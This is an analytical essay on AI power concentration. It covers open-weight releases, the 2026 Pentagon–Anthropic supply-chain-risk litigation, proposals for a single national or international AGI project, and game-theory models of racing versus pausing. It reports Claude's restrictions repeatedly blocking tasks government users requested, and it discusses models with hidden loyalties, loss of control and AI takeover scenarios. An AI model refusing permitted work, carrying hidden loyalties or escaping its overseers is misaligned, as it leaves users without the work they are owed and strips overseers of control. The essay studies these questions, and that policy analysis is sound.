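Competition between states can stop one from conquering the rest but may still leave people unprotected from their own governments. Amodei describes a world split into blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which each power uses its own advanced AI to repress its people. Those people would find it very hard to overthrow their rulers because they would have no powerful AI themselves.

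The race could also leave one winner with sole control of advanced AI. Rivals protect against this as long as the race stays close, but each is trying to get far ahead, and a government afraid of losing might merge its developers into one project.

### Spreading power with open-weight models

Releasing a model's weights can spread power without relying on any company's continued goodwill. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't raise the price, cut off a political opponent or quietly change how the copies behave. Outsiders can check the model for hidden loyalties, though current methods might miss a well-made one. Citizens and smaller countries also get some of the capability that a ruler or dominant company has.

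In summer 2026 the American technology industry largely took this side. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model, on 27 July, and some US officials called for restrictions on Chinese models. In a joint letter, 32 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). Google signed later. Anthropic was the only major frontier developer that neither signed nor publicly supported the letter.

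Altman described the choice that summer as "AI authoritarianism or liberty", and argued that trading liberty for safety had always been a long-term loss. OpenAI makes limited use of the freedom it is asking for. It has released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, as TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* notes, but it keeps its best models closed.

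The case against open weights is that they also give power to people who want to hurt others. Users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it if it turns out to help people make biological weapons. Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment quickly for huge numbers of people. He is more hopeful that defenders can keep up with cyberattacks. If he is right, the strongest reason to withhold weights is a model's biological abilities, and a country could restrict those without banning all open models.

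Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has accused Anthropic of exaggerating risks to get regulation that would hurt open models and reduce competition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Anthropic does benefit commercially when customers can't download a free alternative, but that doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

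Open weights also spread power less evenly than they seem to, because people with the same model can't all run the same number of copies. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each. A university or a criminal gang could rent that much, but a government with 100,000 processors could run thousands of copies. Open weights help most against market dominance, and they give citizens some means of resisting a ruler. They offer little protection against a laboratory whose secret models are far better than anything public.

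### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI company could limit what its own government did with its models. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude in military operations since 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", the radio station WFMD reported. Anthropic refused two uses, domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

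The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides were arguing mostly about who should set the limits. If the department could do whatever was lawful, the limits would depend on how the government read the law. Amodei's example of recorded public conversations shows how much the law might allow. But if Anthropic set the limits, a private company would have a say in how the country fought its wars.

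On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a *supply chain risk*, a legal category for suppliers that endanger national security. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, "even if unrelated to the military", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth issued a formal determination on 3 March.

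Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, limits that sounded much like Anthropic's. But it allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law and policy to define the limits. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording about surveillance of Americans.

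Anthropic challenged the government under two different laws and got opposite answers.

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August. She called the evidence for the government's actions "slim", and found that they amounted to "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported. The government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, she wrote, and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model.
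- In Washington, an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation then under way.

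The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But under the law it was applying, the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the judges quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

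The majority worried that Anthropic might change Claude to block work that the Pentagon considered necessary. This resembles the fear of hidden loyalties, and it is generally a reasonable worry for an army. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the same argument more broadly, that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. On this view, officials who answer to voters should decide what the army's software does during a war, not a company's executives.

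But Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law didn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The evidence of manipulation was also thin. The government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every AI supplier trains its own models, so that reasoning could apply to any of them.

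### Did rivals restrain Anthropic or undercut it?

Anthropic couldn't dictate terms to the Pentagon because other companies were willing to supply it. That should reassure anyone who mainly fears that a firm will overpower its government. But it is alarming for someone who mainly fears a leader who escapes domestic checks, since the government could punish one company for refusing and buy from another the same day.

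OpenAI's agreement makes the second conclusion less certain. If the agreement's limits hold, Anthropic's refusal may have helped set a standard that OpenAI then felt obliged to match. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court. Outsiders can't tell whether the limits hold, because they can't see how the Pentagon uses any of these models on classified networks.

Rivals also couldn't fully replace Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials asked the appeals court in October to reconsider, citing the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. A refusal has more force when it comes from the company with the best model, and a monopolist's refusal would have the most. But a government that depended on a single supplier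 would also have the strongest reason to take that supplier over.

The number of buyers mattered as well as the number of sellers. Anthropic could do without the Pentagon's business because it had many private customers, and its share of American businesses kept growing through the summer. The February ban threatened this independence by forcing every defence contractor to choose between Anthropic and the military, even for unrelated work. A court preserved those sales when Lin ruled against the government, while rival developers did nothing to protect them. This suggests that a company's freedom to refuse depends at least as much on judges as on competition.

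The former officials warned that other developers will bargain differently if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a blacklisting. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

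## Would one joint project be safer than several rival ones?

The Pentagon had to bargain with Anthropic because it didn't own Claude. A government that ran its country's only advanced AI project would have nobody to bargain with, and no domestic companies would be racing each other. Some people think a single project would be safer, while others think it would create the concentrated control that rivalry is meant to prevent.

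### What the proposals would merge

The best-known proposal is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, the top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies and give AI supplies top priority in defence purchasing. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies". The companies would therefore stay separate rather than merge, and public money would help them go faster. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme as a model because it drew on the whole of society.

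Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. According to SoylentNews, Altman said early in 2026 that AGI might be better as a government project, though he didn't think nationalisation was likely.

International versions differ mainly in who may join. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose one secure facility that every country could join and that alone could train advanced models. Members would ban all other training runs above about 10²⁴ calculations and have cloud companies enforce the ban. The facility would start with models it could prove safe and stop whenever it could no longer do so. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that better algorithms would make the limit less effective, and they don't address whether governments would agree to the plan.

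Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a project designed to be easier for the United States to accept. A US-led coalition of democracies would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI. Members would need the coalition's approval for any other training run above 10²⁷ calculations, a limit a thousand times higher. MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so it wouldn't be slow at first. He would accept getting AGI earlier in return for a lead large enough to allow pauses later.

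A third design would merge only the training. One body would train and safety-test the largest models, and several private companies would adapt them and sell the results. Customers could still choose between suppliers, but western companies would no longer race each other to train bigger models.

### Racing

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one western project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They define a merger as combining all the projects or closing all but the leader, so that only one organisation trains new models from scratch. They expect a merger to reduce racing within the West, as most of the race models predict when there are fewer firms. The reduction may be small, because teams inside a single project can also compete and regulation could slow separate companies. A single project would also lose the incentive to outdo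 rivals on safety.

The effect on the race with China depends partly on the size of the American lead, because a country that is further ahead can pause for longer before a rival catches up. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of its nearest Chinese one. It can pause for two months before a competitor catches up, while a merged American project could pause for eight. If China responded by merging its own developers and halved the gap, the American project could still pause for four.

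But a law that made all the American companies pause together would provide the same eight months without a merger. So this argument for merging depends largely on governments being bad at regulating several companies at once. Hadshar and Davidson think such regulation is "pretty feasible", though they accept that good rules are hard to write for a new field. They also point out that pooled computing power could lengthen the lead, while bureaucracy and lost innovation could shorten it. And politicians who had created a project to beat China, they add, might refuse to pause it.

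### Security against theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of the research behind it. A single joint project would have fewer systems to defend than several rival ones, and it could use the government's best security.

A critic commenting on the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* uses invented numbers to illustrate the security advantage of a single project. Suppose hackers have a 50% chance of robbing a single project. With three projects, they have to divide their effort, so their chance of robbing each one falls to 33%, but their chance of robbing at least one rises to 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance for each would have to fall to about 21%.

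The authors agree that a single project would probably be more secure, but they care more about whether several could be secure enough. One of them expects the US government could protect two to five projects to the second-highest level on RAND's security scale, and maybe to the highest, which RAND considers out of reach for now.

A merger might also weaken security. Three laboratories with 100 employees each have 300 people who could leak secrets, while a national project might hire 1,000. The project would also be a more tempting target, and attacks might start before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect merging to be more effective against criminals and weaker states than against China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to attack.

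### Concentrated power

A merger would make it easier to stage a coup through hidden loyalties or exclusive access, because no Western rival would be left to expose a model that had been tampered with. The project could also keep its best models to itself without losing customers to a competitor, leaving the rest of the world much weaker by comparison. It would also be closer to the government than any one of several companies could be, because the president has limited attention to divide among them.

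It's less clear how much a merger would concentrate power. If one company was going to pull far ahead anyway, the difference might be small. Merging could even spread power, though this is unlikely. Separate companies might put the United States so far ahead that it could dominate China, while a bureaucratic national project would not.

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging is "probably net bad" because of this danger. They don't expect it to improve safety much, since they think China would race harder and regulation could restrain western companies. They hold this view loosely, and think that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen.

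They also reject the argument that people should start designing a good merger now because one is coming anyway. Rising training costs may reduce the number of developers without leaving only one. Governments can also get much of what they want without owning anything. For example, early in 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president make companies accept government contracts.

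### How likely is loss of control?

One critic wrote that the authors' case depends "entirely" on the belief that AI is unlikely to take over. The authors put the chance of doom from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) below 10%. They hadn't modelled the trade-off.

Suppose that merging rival projects cuts the chance of losing control of AI by a fifth but adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Merging is then safer only if the chance of losing control is above 25%. It would remove 2 points of that risk if the chance were 10%, and 10 points if it were 50%. The threshold would actually be a little lower, because a dictator needs AI that obeys him, so dictatorship becomes less likely as loss of control becomes more likely.

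The authors replied that merging might still be a mistake even for someone much more worried than they are, because it could make the race with China worse. This amounts to doubting that a merger would reduce the chance of losing control by a fifth, as the calculation assumes. If merging doesn't reduce that chance at all, it is harmful however high the chance is. The critics therefore need to claim both that loss of control is likely and that a merger would make it much less likely.

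Another reader supported the second claim by comparing each AGI project to a draw from an urn that contains some disastrous AIs. If every project has an independent 5% chance of drawing one, six projects have a 26% chance of at least one disaster. The reader argued that a safe AI built three months earlier might not help much, because destroying is easier than defending.

The authors answered that more projects also mean more attempts at making AI safe. One careful laboratory could share its solution, or prove to regulators that safe development is possible, leaving other developers no excuse for being unsafe. One of the authors thought this effect was stronger for now, but that it could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. He later wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six, which would be an argument for fewer competitors without a monopoly.

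### From AGI project to world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, considers what would happen if an AGI project succeeded. Someone has to decide whom an AGI obeys when its instructions are unclear, and the obvious answer is the project's governing board. If recursive self-improvement then quickly produced superintelligence, the board would have a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Everyone else would have only the power the board chose to give back, so the project would in effect be a world government, even if nobody had planned one.

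This requires AI that people can control, and progress that is fast, sustained and independent of outsiders. A project that needed new foreign chips every few months would be much easier to stop. MacAskill and Hadshar don't know how likely these conditions are, but think nobody can rule them out.

They consider a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could seize it first. A national project has no government above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A coalition would be even harder to stop, since it might include those countries. They still favour a coalition in this scenario, because its members could resist if it turned authoritarian. A joint project may therefore make a world government more likely but a world dictatorship less likely.

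They would limit control to democracies, partly because the United States is unlikely to share power with everyone. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. They argue that going from one ruler to 100 million voters adds far more diversity of values than going from there to 8 billion people, though most of the people excluded would presumably disagree.

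The arrangement would be temporary because nobody yet knows how to design a good world government, and people might do better with more thought and AI's help. MacAskill's draft treaty would have members replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But a deadline only works if somebody can enforce it, and by then the project might be stronger than everyone else combined.

### What could bind a sole project?

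Rules are the easiest check on a sole project to create, but also the easiest to abandon. A law could stop the project from lobbying or buying media companies, and could make it disclose its capabilities and sell access to its models. But a sole project could stop serving customers and carry on as before, whereas a company with rivals would lose those customers to them. Secrecy would also weaken oversight. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. Courts could help, but Judge Lin took until August to rule on the February ban on Anthropic, which would be a long wait during rapid recursive self-improvement.

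Having separate companies sell the models makes cheating easier to detect, because the companies would notice if the project stopped sharing its latest work. They couldn't prevent this, however, and the project would always have each new model first.

MacAskill would divide control among nine founding countries, following Intelsat, the US-led organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value. Unlike AGI, though, a satellite network had no potential to overpower the governments that owned it.

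The United States would hold 52% of the shares in the AGI project, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that obey the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them.

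The rule requiring the founders' consent is essential because companies could buy shares but not votes. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, just over the two-thirds needed. Yet the draft treaty MacAskill attached to his proposal omits this rule and requires only the two-thirds vote.

He backs up the votes with physical controls. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders could shut down the data centres. If it proves technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock a model. This protects a stored model better than a running one, because the computers that run it must be able to read the weights. A president who wanted sole control could try to copy the weights or disable the switches in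 the American data centres, but he would risk immediately losing the computing power abroad. Allies could also cut off chipmaking equipment, but that would work slowly, since he would keep the chips he already had.

Recent American conduct gives allies reason to want such controls and to doubt that they would hold. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, because of a domestic cybersecurity concern. Leicht (2026) writes in *The Moonshot* that the government cut off allied countries without seriously considering the effect on them.

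Bostrom would rely on property rights instead. AI development would stay in regulated companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. He notes that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8% of humanity from ownership, though under his own plan the rich would own most of the shares. Dangerous projects would need the consent of both a company and its government, and investors would lose money if the government seized the company. The government might still do so if it thought superintelligence was close. Bostrom doesn't say whether there should be one such company or several, though he notes that a company's refusal to build something harmful would have less effect if it had rivals.

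## Is it in a nation's interest to race for superintelligence?

The proposed American Manhattan Project and MacAskill's coalition of democracies would both try to stay ahead of China. Racing makes sense only if reaching superintelligence first is worth the danger of hurrying. States have more at stake than companies do, because a state that falls behind might lose its independence.

### The case for racing

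The best-known argument for racing is *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the series *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

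Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could get through a century of military research in less than a decade. If research moved ten times faster than normal, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of normal progress, about the lead the coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Both he and Amodei fear that nuclear weapons might not deter a state with that lead. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months' lead might be decisive if AI speeds up its own development enough.

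Aschenbrenner also fears that an authoritarian winner would rule forever, since robotic soldiers and police would never join a coup or a revolt. He says he favours democracy partly because he doesn't know which values are right, and free societies can correct their mistakes. That is a good reason to fear any permanent dictatorship, whether Chinese or American.

His third argument is that a large lead leaves time for safety. Developers may need to stop at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control what they have built. A country with a two-year lead could pause that long and stay ahead, but a two-month lead would be too short. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for China accepting safety rules.

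He has little hope for a treaty before then. Cold War arms control left each side with thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built a few more gained very little. But a country that cheated on an AI treaty could gain everything if a few months' lead is decisive.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also wants to preserve the American lead, but he would slow down sooner. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI do what its makers intend) could greatly reduce the risk if done before models reach critical levels of capability. He would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments before the race is decided.

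*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, objects to Amodei's focus on whether China is autocratic. It argues that other countries should ask whether China is aggressive, since a government can repress its own people without threatening other countries. This is a fair objection to treating every Chinese advance as a threat. It is less convincing if superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, because a peaceful government might later become aggressive and nobody would be able to stop it.

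### The same assumptions make racing dangerous

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main assumptions behind the race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, that governments know this, and that they care above all about survival. It argues that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

The first danger is war. If an American project is going to cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China has a reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the conflict small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

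- China hasn't realised what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no need to.
- China doesn't know how far the project has got. That is unlikely, since huge data centres are hard to hide.
- China expects to win. But then the race is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

The long lead that Aschenbrenner wants for safety would also give China the strongest reason to attack, which is a serious problem for his plan. Better security has a similar drawback, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing research has more reason to use force. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, but still thinks a healthy lead is the safest path.

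The second danger is loss of control. If AI's military value grows slowly, other countries have time to copy the technology or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability. Methods for controlling AI are also most likely to fail after such a jump, and an AI that could defeat every other army could presumably defeat its owner's army too.

The third is that the few people in charge of the project would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. Aschenbrenner hopes that American checks and balances would restrain them. Katzke and Futerman reply that a race would force the country to build superintelligence quickly and secretly, which is when those checks work worst.

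Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add the simpler worry that the United States might start a race and lose it. They also point out that a lead gives time for safety work only if the government wants to use it that way. In their view, the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants "global AI dominance", has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

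Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman about *preventive war*, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might go to war believing it was ahead.

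Governments' doubts about superintelligence weaken the trap that Katzke and Futerman describe. A government might believe in superintelligence enough to spend $100 billion on it, but not enough to risk a war that could destroy its cities. Both governments could then race for years without fighting. The danger of war would become acute only near the end of the race, when the evidence for superintelligence was hard to ignore.

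### What each side gains from restraint

Katzke and Futerman use a payoff table to argue that the race is a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, starts with a prisoner's dilemma and changes it in two steps. The numbers below are one state's payoffs in each situation, and only their order is supposed to matter.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
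|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| *Against racing to AGI*: the case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the risks of a race added | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With a less certain prize as well | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Katzke and Futerman's printed table assigns the payoff of 2 to the state that holds back alone, but their argument only works if that payoff goes to the state that races alone, as it does here. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is valued at 10. If it were valued at 3, the threshold would be 50%.

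*Against racing to AGI* lowers the payoff from 2 to 1 when both nations race, because a race brings dangers that better alignment wouldn't remove. For example, people could use obedient AI to seize power, or gradually hand so many decisions to it that they could no longer take them back. Laws and treaties also take time to write, however capable AI becomes.

Supporters of racing sometimes reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers get half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use to a developer who can't risk stopping when a model fails them.

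The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not dominate anyone. A state might need a lead of fifteen generations of AI rather than one, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it got that far ahead. Extremely fast progress might create such a lead, but it would also raise the chance that no government stayed in control.

In the last row, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race. But the paper also argues that cooperation has benefits beyond avoiding a race, such as joint safety research. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a state would do better to hold back whenever it was more than 50% sure that its rival would too.

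A better reason to hold back is that each state's choice affects the other's. Suppose China will certainly race if the United States does. With the numbers in the last row, racing is then worth 1 to the United States, and holding back is worth more if the chance that China races anyway is below 67%. Even with the numbers in the case for racing, holding back is better if that chance is below 33%. This argument requires that China can see the United States holding back, and that the United States can survive being wrong about China.

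Katzke and Futerman show how an exaggerated estimate of a rival's ambitions could start a race that neither side wanted. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. Suppose they also regard any Chinese superintelligence as just as disastrous as losing control of their own. They should then build it, but if they thought the chance of China building it was only 5%, they should not.

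### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that no great power would let another win the race for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang now leads AI development at Meta. They compare the race to nuclear deterrence under "mutual assured destruction" and call their version *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which each power knows that if it bids for dominance, its rivals will wreck the project.

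The rivals would begin by spying. They might then pay or blackmail insiders to spoil the training, hack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Data centres above ground can't currently be protected against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and the rivals could sabotage it before it was finished.

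Hendrycks and colleagues believe this kind of deterrence already exists, though governments would need to maintain it. They suggest that states build their data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and make clear what would provoke an attack. They do not expect a voluntary moratorium to work, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking.

*Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence as worth studying but raises several doubts. AI may make data centres much harder to hack, which would leave missiles as the only threat. Both sides would also have to agree roughly where the danger line was, but each advance in AI could move it. And better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers advance AI without giant data centres, so sabotage could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it.

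The threat is most believable against one large government compound whose declared aim is to build superintelligence, so it is a good argument against a Manhattan Project. Chinese leaders would find it much harder to justify bombing several companies' data centres that also serve customers, even if one of those companies was closer to superintelligence than any government.

### When would a pause be stable?

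Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when two self-interested states would pause without anyone forcing them to. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. In the model, each state either races or pauses. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. If a state that paused wins, there is none. Four quantities determine what the states do:

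- The *capability gap* (Δ) is how far ahead the leader is. It is 0 when the two are level.
- The *winner's advantage* (*W*) runs from 0, when coming second is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The *cost of uncontrolled AI* (*C*) is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
- *Technological uncertainty* (σ) reduces the effect of a lead on who wins.

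If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*. In a catastrophe, each gets −*C*. If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and a larger σ makes that lead matter less. Racing while the other state pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to one's lead. When σ is 0.1 and the states start level, this raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

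Suppose that the two states are level and the winner takes everything. If both pause, each expects a payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 only when *C* is above about 1.6. Below that value, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". When *C* is between 1.6 and about 8.9, they face a trust dilemma ("Trust"). Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony").

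The fourth outcome, "Subversion", arises only when one state is well ahead. Suppose the gap is 0.2, so the leader wins 88% of the time if both make the same choice. The leader then pauses whenever *C* is above about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. But the other state can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, so it keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Above that, both pause without having to trust each other.

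A lead therefore makes the leader more careful, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but it also makes the follower harder to persuade to pause. When *C* was 2, two evenly matched states could keep a mutual pause if they trusted each other, but with a gap of 0.2 the follower would refuse.

### What a belief in winner-takes-all does

In the same model, much depends on the size of the prize. The table gives results for two states that are level in the race, again with σ at 0.1.

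| Winner's advantage (*W*) | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause whatever the rival does | Trust needed when *C* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 79% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 20% |

The last column shows how sure a state must be that its rival will pause for pausing to be its own better choice. Leaders who believe that the winner takes everything need to be 79% sure, while those who think the loser would keep 30% of the value of winning need to be only 42% sure, even though the danger from AI is the same. Telling a government that second place means subjugation therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, whether or not the claim is true.

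Uncertainty about who will win makes cutting corners less rewarding, as it does in races between firms. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1 and the winner still takes everything, the first two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but one of the two states always wins in their formula, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins.

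The word "moratorium" makes the result sound stronger than it is. When both states pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence eventually, and without risk. We can therefore use the thresholds to judge when states would choose to develop it carefully, but they are much less useful for judging whether states would give it up for decades, or what they would do if nobody knew how to make it safe.

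Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that real governments can respond to each other over time and have elections to win. They think the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI is rising, citing warnings from researchers and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. But only a few people in Washington and Beijing would decide whether to race, and a public warning may not change their minds.

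### The risk leaders would accept

The probability of losing control matters as much as the severity. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, with a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, a mutual pause between two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race would be stable only if *C* were above about 2.9. With a 30% risk, the threshold would be 0.6.

Some leaders might regard defeat as no better than extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials would accept a risk above 10% to avoid falling behind. In the moratorium model, this attitude corresponds to *W* = 1 and *C* = 0. Two evenly matched states would then race unless the risk of catastrophe reached about 50%, because racing alone makes victory almost certain while a mutual pause gives each an even chance.

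Scientists on the original Manhattan Project were far more cautious. When some of them feared the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. They tested the bomb only after calculations put the risk below that. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so optimists and pessimists can each defend their own estimate of the risk, and a government that wants to race can choose the lower one.

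### Could each side check the other?

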